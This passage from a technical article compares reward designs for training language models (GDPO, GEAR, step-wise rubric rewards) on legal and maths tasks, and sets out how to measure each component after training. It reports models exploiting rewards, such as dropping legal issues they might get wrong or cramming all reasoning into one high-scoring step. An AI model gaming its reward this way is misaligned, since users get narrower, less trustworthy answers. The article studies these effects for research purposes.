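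The plain average used the same measure of precision, but it led to recall 6.3 points lower than $F_\beta$ with $\beta$ = 1. Ryu and colleagues found that high precision made up for low recall during training. In an average, a point of precision always adds as much to the reward as a point of recall. Under $F_\beta$, a small gain in recall adds $\beta^2(P/R)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in precision. With $\beta$ = 1, precision of 50% and recall of 25%, it adds four times as much, so the reward gives a model that has become too selective a strong incentive to cover more.

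Putting more weight on recall did not always increase it, since $\beta$ = 2 did worse than $\beta$ = 1.25 on both measures. FORK also depends on judging whether a sentence is necessary, which is difficult. The training judge's verdicts on this had a correlation of only 0.53 with those of a panel of stronger models. Breadth again suffered on ResearchQA, where it mattered most, with recall of 58.9% under FORK and 64.4% under the weighted sum.

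In a court case, precision could be conditional correctness and recall could be issue correctness. If a response raises $m$ of $N$ issues and decides $k$ correctly, then with $\beta$ = 1

$$F_1=\frac{2k}{m+N}$$

Raising another issue increases this only if the chance of deciding it correctly is above $k/(m+N)$. For the untrained model's average response to a case with seven issues, that threshold is 21%, even if the issue has no effect on the order. The threshold rises as the response gets better, reaching 46% for the seventh issue after six correct decisions out of six. The present score has no such threshold apart from the issue's effect on the order, so this version of FORK would give the court model a second reason to omit issues.

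A designer can lower the 21% threshold to about 11% by using issue coverage as recall, or to 7% by setting $\beta$ to 2. A precision score based on the court's list of issues would also count a relevant issue that the court never discussed as padding, even though a lawyer might welcome it.

### Normalizing each component separately

The order dominates the court score because it varies much more between responses than the issue points do. One remedy is to put the components on the same scale before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, compute a separate advantage for each component and add those:

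$$A_i=\sum_c w_c\,\frac{r_{i,c}-\text{mean}(r_c)}{\text{std}(r_c)}$$

Here $r_{i,c}$ is response $i$'s score on component $c$, and the mean and standard deviation are over the responses to the same prompt. A final step rescales the result over the whole batch. The weights $w_c$ now apply to components with equal spread, so they work roughly as a designer would expect.

Suppose two responses are scored on two yes-or-no criteria and one response fails both. Ordinary GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it meets one criterion or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for meeting one and 1.41 for meeting both.

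With weights of 5, 3 and 2 for the order, issue correctness and issue coverage, and under the earlier assumption that issues are independent, GDPO would change the court score considerably:

| | Ordinary GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Order's share of the variance | 90% | 56% |
| Issue correctness's share | 6% | 28% |
| Issue coverage's share | 4% | 17% |
| Correlation with a right order below which coverage falls | −0.28 | −0.75 |
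| Break-even chance of deciding an issue correctly | 20% | about 6% |

Most of the benefit of the 7-point coverage weight is therefore available without changing the nominal weights. Equal weights would prevent coverage from falling in this simple model, but would cut the order's share to 24%.

The published experiments test other pairs of goals. In one, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the format was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Some researchers prefer to omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation for other reasons, but the model never learned the format when trained that way.

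In another experiment, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model received one reward for solving maths problems and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult high-school competition.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
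| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Staying short is much easier than solving the problem, and models trained with either method learned to stay short first. GDPO reduced the damage to accuracy but did not prevent it. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better, especially together with GDPO.

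In the court score, naming issues is probably the easy component, so GDPO would share the main weakness of a higher coverage weight. GDPO also magnifies small differences. If seven of eight responses get the same coverage score and the eighth gets a lower one, the eighth has a coverage advantage of −2.47, however small the gap. A single mistake by the judge could cause that gap, and the training judge in the court study was not very reliable.

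### Making the order depend on the issues

The rules so far treat the order and the issues as separate sources of points. A designer can instead reduce the credit for a right order when the response hasn't discussed what the order depends on. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, built a general version of this called GEAR. Before training, a language model marks which criteria are prerequisites for others. The credit for criterion $i$ is then

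$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in\text{Pa}(i)}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's score for the criterion, $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of its prerequisites, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if prerequisite $j$ fails. The default is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. If a criterion makes sense only in a certain context, such as a warning that applies only to medical advice, the share is 0. The reward is the weighted sum of these adjusted credits.

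PLawBench, one of the three benchmarks, consists of legal case problems with their own rubrics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.2 after training with GEAR and 68.4 with the plain sum, averaged over three runs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 76.9 with GEAR and 69.5 with the plain sum. These are total rubric scores, so they don't show whether the models raised more issues or decided them better.

Cutting the credit to zero whenever a prerequisite failed scored 65.0, compared with 66.7 for the plain sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that this rule removes valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. ProRubric is similarly strict but did better than the sum, perhaps because its judge gives one verdict for a whole group instead of several that can each be wrong.

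A simpler option is to write the prerequisites into the text of the criteria and keep the summed reward. This recovered about half of GEAR's gain, averaged over the benchmarks and both models. The relations have to be sensible, since randomly rearranging them gave slightly worse results on HealthBench than using none.

The issue trees in the court data already contain relations of this kind. Suppose raising an issue near the root is a weak prerequisite for the order, so leaving it out reduces the order's 5 points to 3. At the Gemma-3-12B rates, leaving the issue out earns 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 points on average. Raising it and deciding it wrongly earns only 0.29 points directly for the mention, but adding 5 × 0.29 for the order brings the average to 1.74. The model therefore earns more by raising the issue, even if it is certain to decide it wrongly.

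The response meets the prerequisite here just by raising the issue. If it had to decide the issue correctly, a mistake would also reduce the credit for the order, and the model would get a higher expected reward by leaving the issue out whenever its chance of deciding it correctly was below about 8%.

One legal objection is that the three conditions in the insurance case are alternative grounds for dismissal, and GEAR does not model alternatives. Treating all three as prerequisites would penalize a short answer that is logically complete. A designer might still want to penalize that answer, but for omitting the other grounds rather than for bad logic.

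**A minimum level of coverage.** A blunter rule is to award the points for the order only if the response raises at least a certain number of issues. This is the conditional reward from the maths experiment, with coverage as the condition. The threshold has to be chosen carefully. If the untrained model independently raises each of seven issues 59.5% of the time, a minimum of four would deny the order points to 30% of its responses, and a minimum of five would deny them to 59%. Once a response reaches the minimum, the rule doesn't reward raising more issues.

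Reversing the condition, so that issue points count only when the court order is right, would be a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. If the court order were essential, 64% of the untrained model's responses would score zero however well they handled the issues. When all eight responses got the order wrong, they would all score zero, and the issue points would no longer encourage broader coverage.

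*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a more flexible way to enforce a minimum. The designer states a limit, for example that no more than 10% of responses may raise fewer than four issues. Training then adjusts the size of the penalty, typically with an update such as

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(v-0.1)\big)$$

where $v$ is the share of responses that break the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty $\lambda$ grows while violations are too common and shrinks once they are rare, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. The method also standardizes each term before combining them, as GDPO does, because otherwise a change in one penalty alters the influence of all the other terms.

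A limit like this is only as reliable as the judge that checks it. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, uses a very crude limit, deducting 0.6 when the reasoning trace is empty, which is easy to detect. Judging whether a paragraph really raises a legal issue is much harder, and a lenient judge could pass a model that doesn't meet the minimum.

### A broad and a narrow answer

Two responses to a seven-issue case show how much the choice of rule matters. Both predict the right order, but the broad one raises six issues and decides four correctly, while the narrow one raises three and decides all of them correctly.

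To keep the totals comparable, the order is always worth 5 points, and each rule distributes the other 5. For the conjunction, the issues are split into groups of three, two and two. The narrow response gets every issue right in the group of three, and the broad response has one mistake or omission in each group.

| Rule for the issue points | Broad response | Narrow response |
|---|---|---|
| Present weighted sum | 8.43 | 7.14 |
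| Conjunction within groups | 5.00 | 7.14 |
| Harmonic mean, recall = issue correctness | 8.08 | 8.00 |
| Harmonic mean, recall = issue coverage | 8.75 | 8.00 |

The conjunction reverses the ranking, even though the broad response decides more issues correctly. The conjunction's score depends heavily on where the mistakes fall. If they were all in the group of three, the broad response would score 7.86 and rank higher. The harmonic mean either makes the two responses nearly equal or clearly favors the broad one, depending on how recall is defined.

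If the broad response gets the order wrong, it loses 5 points and falls behind the narrow one under all four rules, scoring 3.43 under the present sum. With a minimum of four issues, the narrow response would lose its 5 points for the order and score 2.14, so the broad response would win despite its wrong order. A lawyer who wants issues to check might accept that ranking, but someone who only needs to know how the case will end would not.

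## Rewarding individual reasoning steps

GRPO gives a whole response one advantage, so it discourages sound steps when the final answer is wrong and reinforces mistakes when the final answer is right.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often this happens in mathematics. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode and had a language model judge each step. Their counts, which cover 997 of the solutions, are:

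| Final answer | Solutions | Steps | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 388 | 1,928 | 1,578 | 350 (18.2%) |
| Wrong | 609 | 3,252 | 1,622 (49.9%) | 1,630 |

Half of the solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. Slightly more than half of all the right steps were in solutions with a wrong answer, where a reward for the whole response would usually discourage them.

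The 49.9% may be too high. The judge was instructed to assume the earlier steps were correct, so it counts a valid deduction from an earlier mistake as a correct step.

### Tying each criterion to a step

Xie and colleagues' method needs a rubric for each problem. GPT-5 wrote several solutions to each of about 16,500 problems, then compared the correct ones with the incorrect ones and listed what distinguished them. Most criteria describe a key step, while others describe a common mistake or an unusually good idea.

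The model being trained must write its solution under numbered step headings. The judge reports whether each criterion applies to the solution and which step it concerns. Key steps share 0.8 points, good ideas share 1 point, and mistakes share a deduction of 1 point. If there are five key steps, performing one correctly earns 0.16 points.

Adding up the points for step $k$ of response $i$ gives $d_{k,i}$. The advantage for every token in that step is

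$$\hat A_{k,i}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage, where $r_i$ depends almost entirely on the final answer. The second compares step $k$ with the same-numbered step in other responses to the problem, excluding any where the judge tied no criterion to that step.

Suppose half of the responses have the right answer, so the first term is about +1 for each correct response. An average step in a correct response gets +1, but a step 1.5 standard deviations below the average for its step number gets −0.5. Training then discourages that step even though the answer was right.

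Comparing steps by number is crude, since one response may do in step 2 what another does in step 3, but some comparison is necessary. Without the second normalization, the model learned to put all its reasoning into a single step that earned all the points, and average accuracy dropped from 72.5% to 56.8%. Normalizing the answer reward separately mattered much less, since merging that reward with the rubric score before assigning credit to steps lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points.

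### What changed in mathematics

The main comparison is with Rubrics as Rewards, a method from Gunjal and colleagues that gives one rubric score to the whole response. Both methods used the same rubrics and judge. The table also includes DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, which in this comparison rewarded only the answer.

| | Untrained | DAPO | Rubrics as Rewards | Step-wise rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
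| Average accuracy on six benchmarks, 8B model | 53.40% | 67.26% | 68.96% | 72.53% |
| Average accuracy on six benchmarks, 32B model | 54.63% | 72.31% | 73.06% | 75.81% |
| Right answer with every step right, AIME 2025, 8B | 13.3% | – | 34.5% | 46.7% |
| Repetitive self-correction, AIME 2025, 8B | 56.8% | – | 48.1% | 26.5% |

The accuracy gains of 3.57 and 2.75 points are the most convincing result. Step-wise rewards also did better when the rubric contained only key steps, only mistakes or only good ideas. The gain for the 8B model shrank to about 2 points with two other judges.

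Xie and colleagues found that the 8B model gained most on benchmarks with longer solutions, where crediting the right step matters more. However, the 32B model gained 6.6 points on Minerva, the benchmark with the shortest solutions, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The rise in fully correct reasoning, from 10 of 29 problems to 14 of 30, is much less certain and could easily be due to chance.

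The figures for repetition come from 960 responses per model. A response counted as repetitive if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted its steps, repeated headings or duplicated more than a tenth of its paragraphs. The untrained model was repetitive even more often than the one trained with Rubrics as Rewards, but it averaged only 0.9 self-correction phrases per response, while the trained model averaged 25.4. Step-wise rewards reduced the trained model's average to 14.8.

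### Do answer-only rewards already improve reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding the answer already improves the reasoning, which would make step-level rewards less useful. Yue and colleagues had found that trained models solve fewer problems than untrained ones when both get many attempts (pass@k). Wen and colleagues object that an untrained model often reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and pass@k counts this as success.

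Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one attempt in which both the answer and the reasoning are right. If $D$ of $G$ sampled attempts meet this standard, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

For example, if four of ten attempts have the right answer but only one of them has sound reasoning, pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better on AIME 2024 and 2025 after DAPO training than before it, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and Minerva showed none. An eight-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks.

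Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Suppose a share $p$ of responses have sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\text{flawed: }\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training favors sound reasoning. With $p$ = 0.3, $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.4, sound responses average +0.70 and flawed ones −0.30. But a flawed response that reaches the right answer still gets +0.90, the same as a sound response that reaches it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that many right answers to easy training questions still had flawed reasoning after 180 training steps, and that $\alpha$ may not always exceed $\beta$.

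Other studies found less improvement. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on answers alone. Accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of right answers had flawed reasoning throughout training. This is partly compatible with Wen and colleagues' result. If accuracy doubles from 30% to 60% while the reasoning behind 30% of right answers stays flawed, responses with a right answer and sound reasoning also double, from 21% to 42% of the total. But the studies conflict on whether a right answer becomes more likely to have sound reasoning. They used different models and judges, either of which could explain the difference.

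Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at each point and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. Rewarding only the final answer made the answer depend less on the reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. In 17 tasks, another model became less able to work out the answer from the reasoning. Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The other tasks may not require written reasoning, since training the model to answer directly often worked about as well.

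Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* They found fewer errors in individual steps after answer-only training, but warn that a solution without such errors can still be invalid. Their evidence is weak because the judge classified errors correctly only 57.8% of the time.

In a more direct comparison, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (*AutoRubric*, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on problems that include images. Their strict accuracy measure counts a correct answer only if it matches the conclusion of the model's own reasoning.

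| Reward | Standard accuracy | Strict accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 49.04% | 45.24% | 3.80 |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 47.06% | 6.69 |
| Answer and a judge's rating, no rubric | 53.11% | 49.43% | 3.68 |
| Answer and rubric (*AutoRubric*) | 55.26% | 53.24% | 2.02 |

Answer-only training improved strict accuracy slightly, but it also led to more correct answers that contradicted the reasoning. Adding the rubric raised strict accuracy by another 6.2 points. This gain did not require rewarding individual steps, since *AutoRubric* gives one score to the whole response. Strict accuracy doesn't show that individual steps are valid.

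Together, the studies suggest that answer-only training produces more solutions with both a right answer and sound reasoning, mostly because it produces more right answers. The evidence is mixed on whether it also improves the reasoning behind right answers.

Wen and colleagues define correct reasoning as both accurate and complete, so their argument bears on coverage. It would predict more complete legal reasoning only if complete responses got the order right more often than incomplete ones. That link hasn't been measured for responses to the same court case, and the answer-only run on court cases doesn't help because its coverage score is unpublished.

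### An omitted issue has no step

Step-level methods evaluate the steps in a response, so if the response never raises an issue, no step can gain or lose credit for it. Under Xie and colleagues' method, a missing key step earns zero points, and the judge returns −1 instead of a step number.

Suppose a case has four issues and the model writes four responses, all of which give the right court order. Each response correctly decides the first three issues in steps 1 to 3. Only responses A and B have a fourth step, on whether a landlord acted in good faith.

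| Response | Good-faith issue | Steps right | Issue coverage | Advantage of whole response, court score | Step-wise score for step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | raised, right | 4 of 4 | 100% | +1.59 | +1 |
| B | raised, wrong | 3 of 4 | 100% | +0.12 | −1 |
| C | left out | 3 of 3 | 75% | −0.86 | none |
| D | left out | 3 of 3 | 75% | −0.86 | none |

The court score gives responses A and B, which raise the issue, an average advantage of +0.86, and C and D, which omit it, an average of −0.86. The step-wise scores for raising the issue average zero. They would do so however often the model decided the issue correctly, because the step-wise method compares A only with B and leaves out C and D.

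If the model then stopped raising the good-faith issue, the share of correct steps would rise from 13 of 14 to 12 of 12, and the share of fully correct responses from three of four to four of four. But issue coverage would fall from 88% to 75%.

If each issue has its own numbered step, the break-even for Gemma-3-12B therefore rises from 20% to 32%, the same as under a reward for the order alone. A step-level reward could strengthen the incentive to omit issues, even while it improves the model's accuracy on the issues it raises.

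This doesn't seem to have been a problem in mathematics, where Xie and colleagues' score for key steps rose throughout training. Right answers there usually depend on those steps. In a sample of 100 training responses, those with the right answer met 74% of the key-step criteria, while those with the wrong answer met 25%. In law, by contrast, a single failed condition can be enough to justify the order.

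Some methods can lose issues before scoring starts. *AutoRubric* builds its rubric from steps that recur in the model's own successful attempts, so an issue the model rarely raises would not become a criterion. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps a criterion only if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with a right answer. An issue that never affects the order would drop out, even if a lawyer would want to see it. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of errors as its rubric, and reasoning passes if none of them applies. A brief response could pass easily unless the list includes omissions.

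### Making omissions cost something

To penalize omissions, a step-level reward needs a list of issues that doesn't depend on what the model tends to write, such as the lists court judgments already provide. The reward also has to compare responses issue by issue, and score a response zero on any issue it omits instead of leaving it out of that comparison.

In the example, raising the good-faith issue is worth 0.5 points under the court score, and deciding it correctly is worth another 0.75. The four responses score 1.25, 0.5, 0 and 0 on that issue. After normalization, these become +1.59, +0.12, −0.86 and −0.86, the same as the advantages for the whole responses. But the positive scores now apply only to the passage on good faith, so a mistake on another issue wouldn't reduce them.

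The two negative scores have no passage to apply to. One option is to drop them. At any point in a response, the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so making the good-faith passage more likely already makes skipping it less likely. Another option is to apply the negative scores where the response stops discussing issues and turns to the order.

Splitting the credit within a step would also help. The sentence that raises an issue could receive the points for coverage, and the conclusion could receive the points for correctness. Training would then discourage a wrong conclusion without discouraging the model from raising the issue.

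*CoCA* (2026) compares responses on each criterion separately, then distributes the credit over tokens according to their relevance. A response can therefore lose credit for missing a criterion that others meet, but if it missed the criterion by omitting an issue, the loss may fall on unrelated sentences. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training AI agents, takes the criteria that cite a step and rates the step by the share of them that the response passes. A criterion that cites no step can't affect any rating.

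If no sampled response raises an issue, a designer could add the cited law to the prompt for some of the samples to get a first response that does. Adding the law raised coverage in the court study, but nobody has tested this in training, and the model might learn to raise the issue only when the law is in the prompt.

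## Measuring each component before and after training

Under any of these rewards, the total can rise while one component falls, so an evaluator has to measure the components separately. Medical researchers have the same problem with composite outcomes, which combine several kinds of event into one result. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* gives the example of SYNTAX, a trial that compared bypass surgery with stents. The main outcome was whether a patient died, had a stroke or heart attack, or needed another procedure on the heart's arteries. Within a year, at least one of these events had happened to 12.4% of the surgery patients and 17.8% of the stent patients. The stent patients had more than twice as many repeat procedures but only about a quarter as many strokes. A patient who would accept a second procedure to avoid a stroke could reasonably choose stents, despite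 their worse total.

The most common event tends to determine a composite outcome. In the DREAM trial, the outcome was diabetes or death, and *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* explains that most of the improvement came from fewer cases of diabetes. The court order probably dominates the court score in the same way.

The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* therefore encourages authors to report the effect on each component, preferably in the main text. But *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* found complete reporting in only 65% of the trials it reviewed. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* describes an audit of 16 trials with a significant composite result. In 11 of them, the abstract wrongly implied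 an effect on the most important component.

The court study has a similar gap, since Lee and colleagues published no coverage score for the model trained on the order alone.

### Setting up the comparison

An evaluator should settle four things before looking at any results:

1. **The test cases.** Set aside about 300 cases that play no part in training or in choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model from partway through training). If the evaluator picks the checkpoint with the best score on the test cases, that score will be too high.
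2. **The judge.** Use the same judge, with the same instructions and rubrics, for every model, and don't use the training judge. If the provider updates the judge partway through, score the old responses again.
3. **The prompts and settings.** Give both models the same prompt, temperature and length limit. A longer limit for one model could by itself change how many issues it raises.
4. **The main comparison.** Write down which checkpoint and which components will decide whether training worked.

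NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, also says that the rubrics and graders should always be the same. It allows prompts to differ, because an evaluator who wants to measure each model's best performance may need a different prompt for each. Here the aim is to isolate the effect of training, so the prompt should stay fixed.

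With a single judge, the result may depend on that judge or on how its instructions are worded. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53–70% smaller than they should have been in two applications. Scoring the final comparison again with a second judge and reworded instructions is a way to check for this with little extra effort.

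The evaluator then scores the untrained model and every checkpoint on all components. One response per case is enough to see the trend over training, but the untrained and final models need about eight responses per case. With 300 cases and seven issues per case, those two models require 300 × 7 × 8 × 2 = 33,600 judgments about issues.

The results should go into a table with one row for each combination of issue and response. Each row records the case, the issue's depth in the tree, the checkpoint, whether the response raised the issue, whether it decided the issue correctly, whether the order was right, and the response's length. Every figure in the report can come from this table. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, computes intervals and significance tests from this kind of per-item data.

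### What to report beside the total

The main table should give final-answer correctness, issue coverage, issue correctness and conditional correctness next to the total, for both models. It should also state the formula for conditional correctness, because different formulas can give different results. Suppose one response raises six issues and decides three correctly, while another raises one issue and decides it correctly. Averaging the two responses' rates gives 75%, while pooling their issues gives four correct out of seven, or 57%. Pooling is usually better, because averaging gives a response with one issue as much influence as a response with six, and the rate is undefined for a response that raises none.

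The same table should include response length and the share of responses that reached the length limit. If that share rises during training, some issues may be missing only because responses were cut off before discussing them.

Evaluations should also report coverage separately for each depth in the issue tree. If 30% of issues are deep, average coverage would fall by 6 points if coverage of deep issues fell by 20 points and the rest stayed the same, or if coverage fell by 6 points at every depth. The difference would matter a lot to a lawyer who relies on the model to find narrow questions of fact.

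Evaluators should also break down results by case difficulty, which is simple with Lee and colleagues' test set because it has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard cases. A plain average over the test set gives medium cases a third of the weight, although they make up about half of the full dataset. An evaluator who wants a figure for typical cases should weight the easy, medium and hard groups 1:2:1.

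### Following each issue from one model to the other

Even a full set of averages can't show which issues the model stopped raising. A fall in coverage from 60% to 54% could mean that the model dropped 6% of the issues and added none, or that it dropped 14% and added 8%. It may have been getting the dropped issues right or wrong before training.

A three-by-three table can distinguish these possibilities. For each issue, the evaluator records whether the untrained model and the trained model each did not raise it, raised it but decided it wrongly, or raised it and decided it correctly. The evaluator then counts the issues in each combination of outcomes. Each issue should count as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of issues in its case, so that the totals match averages over cases.

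The two tables below are invented, but both match the court study's rounded averages. The rows show how the untrained model handled 100 issues, and the columns show how the trained model handled the same issues. In the first table, the trained model stops discussing only issues that the untrained model decided wrongly.

| Untrained model | Trained: not raised | Trained: raised, wrong | Trained: raised, right | Total |
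|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not raised | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Raised, wrong | 6 | 16 | 5 | 27 |
| Raised, right | 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 46 | 16 | 38 | 100 |

In the second table, correctly decided issues disappear too.

| Untrained model | Trained: not raised | Trained: raised, wrong | Trained: raised, right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not raised | 32 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| Raised, wrong | 6 | 12 | 9 | 27 |
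| Raised, right | 8 | 2 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 46 | 16 | 38 | 100 |

The two tables have the same coverage, issue correctness and conditional correctness. In the first table, training removed six mistakes and corrected five others, which almost any user would welcome. In the second table, the trained model no longer raises 8 of the 33 issues that the untrained model got right. It makes up for them by deciding other issues correctly, but a lawyer who needed one of those eight is worse off.

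The tables also show whether the model mainly drops the issues it used to get wrong. In the first table, it drops 22% of those issues and none of the ones it used to get right, as Lee and colleagues' explanation predicts. In the second, it drops 22% of the issues it used to get wrong and 24% of those it used to get right, so it doesn't seem to be avoiding the issues that are difficult for it.

Some of these changes would occur without any training, because a model doesn't raise the same issues every time. If the untrained model raised each issue in 60% of its responses, then on average 24 of 100 issues would disappear between one response and the next (0.6 × 0.4), and another 24 would appear. If it raised half of the issues 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, about 12 would disappear. The 14 disappearances in the second table could therefore be mostly due to chance.

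A good control is the same table built from two sets of responses by the untrained model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test in its method for detecting changes in a model's behavior. If 6 correctly decided issues disappear in the control table and 8 disappear after training, training accounts for only about 2 of the 8. With eight responses per model, the evaluator can pair each response from the untrained model with each response from the trained model and average the 64 tables. The control is then the average over all pairs of different responses from the untrained model.

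The control works only if a model's responses vary from one sample to the next. Lee and colleagues sampled the off-the-shelf models at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely next token and so writes nearly the same response each time. The control table would then show almost no change, even for issues that the model would often skip in normal use.

### How large the change is

To see whether a fall in coverage could be due to the choice of test cases, the evaluator should subtract the untrained model's coverage from the trained model's in each case. Suppose the average of these differences over 300 cases is −6 points and their standard deviation is 30 points. The standard deviation is an assumption, since Lee and colleagues didn't publish results for individual cases. The standard error is then

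$$\text{SE}=\frac{30}{\sqrt{300}}\approx 1.7$$

and the 95% interval is −6 ± 1.96 × 1.7, or about −9.4 to −2.6. A fall this large would be unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of cases.

Pairing the results by case makes the interval narrower because some cases are hard for both models. If each model's coverage had a standard deviation of 30 points and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the differences would also have a standard deviation of 30 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 2.4 points and an interval of −10.8 to −1.2.

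Counting each issue as an independent observation would make the interval too narrow. Issues in the same case tend to appear or disappear together, for example when the model writes a short response. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, a guide to statistics for model evaluations, gives a correction that applies here. With $d_i$ as the change in coverage on issue $i$ (−1, 0 or 1) and $n$ as the number of issues, the clustered standard error is

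$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{naive}}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\neq j\,\in\,c}(d_i-\bar d)(d_j-\bar d)}$$

The inner sum runs over pairs of issues in the same case $c$. In the second invented table, where 14 issues disappear and 8 appear, the changes have a standard deviation of about 47 points. With 2,100 issues, the naive standard error is 1.0. A correlation of about 0.3 between changes in the same case would raise the standard error to 1.7. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, clustered standard errors were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones.

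Taking one difference per case, as in the worked example, accounts for this automatically. But cases can also be related to each other, for instance if many come from the same dispute. The evaluator should then cluster the standard errors by dispute, although *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that clustered errors are too small when there are few clusters.

With a standard error of 1.7, an evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 4.8 points. Sampling more responses per case can make smaller changes detectable. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, in paired comparisons, sampling answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, pairing the results and averaging over many answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.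 If two-thirds of the variance in the court example came from sampling, eight responses per case would reduce the standard error from 1.7 to 1.1.

Estimates for subgroups are less precise. For the 100 hard cases, the standard error would be 3.0 with one response each, so the interval for a 6-point fall would be −11.9 to −0.1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends a Bayesian method that keeps the pairing. The bootstrap is the simplest option for conditional correctness, which is a ratio. The evaluator draws 300 cases at random with replacement, recomputes both models' ratios, and repeats this several thousand times to see how much the difference varies.

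The standard error also depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure performance on a fixed set of questions or on all similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST. The interval of −9.4 to −2.6 is for performance on all similar cases. If only these 300 cases mattered, the only noise would come from sampling responses, and the interval would be narrower.

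### Variation between training runs

This interval is for the difference between one untrained model and one trained model. A second training run with a different random seed would produce a different model, whose coverage might fall by 1 point or by 12. More test cases or responses would only measure the same two models more precisely, so they can't show how much training runs differ.

Even a clear fall in coverage in a single run is weak evidence that the reward itself lowers coverage, and the only way to find out is to train again. Suppose the change in coverage averages −6 points over several runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. With three runs, the 95% interval for the average change on the same test cases would be −15.9 to 3.9 points, which includes zero. Five runs would narrow it to −11.0 to −1.0.

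Checkpoints from one run can't replace additional runs, since they all share the same seed and history. As Wang points out, every point on a plot of coverage over training also uses the same questions, so a smooth curve doesn't show how the result would change with different questions. Averaging nearby checkpoints can still reduce noise within a run. In one of Wang's examples, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between two models from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

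### Testing several components at once

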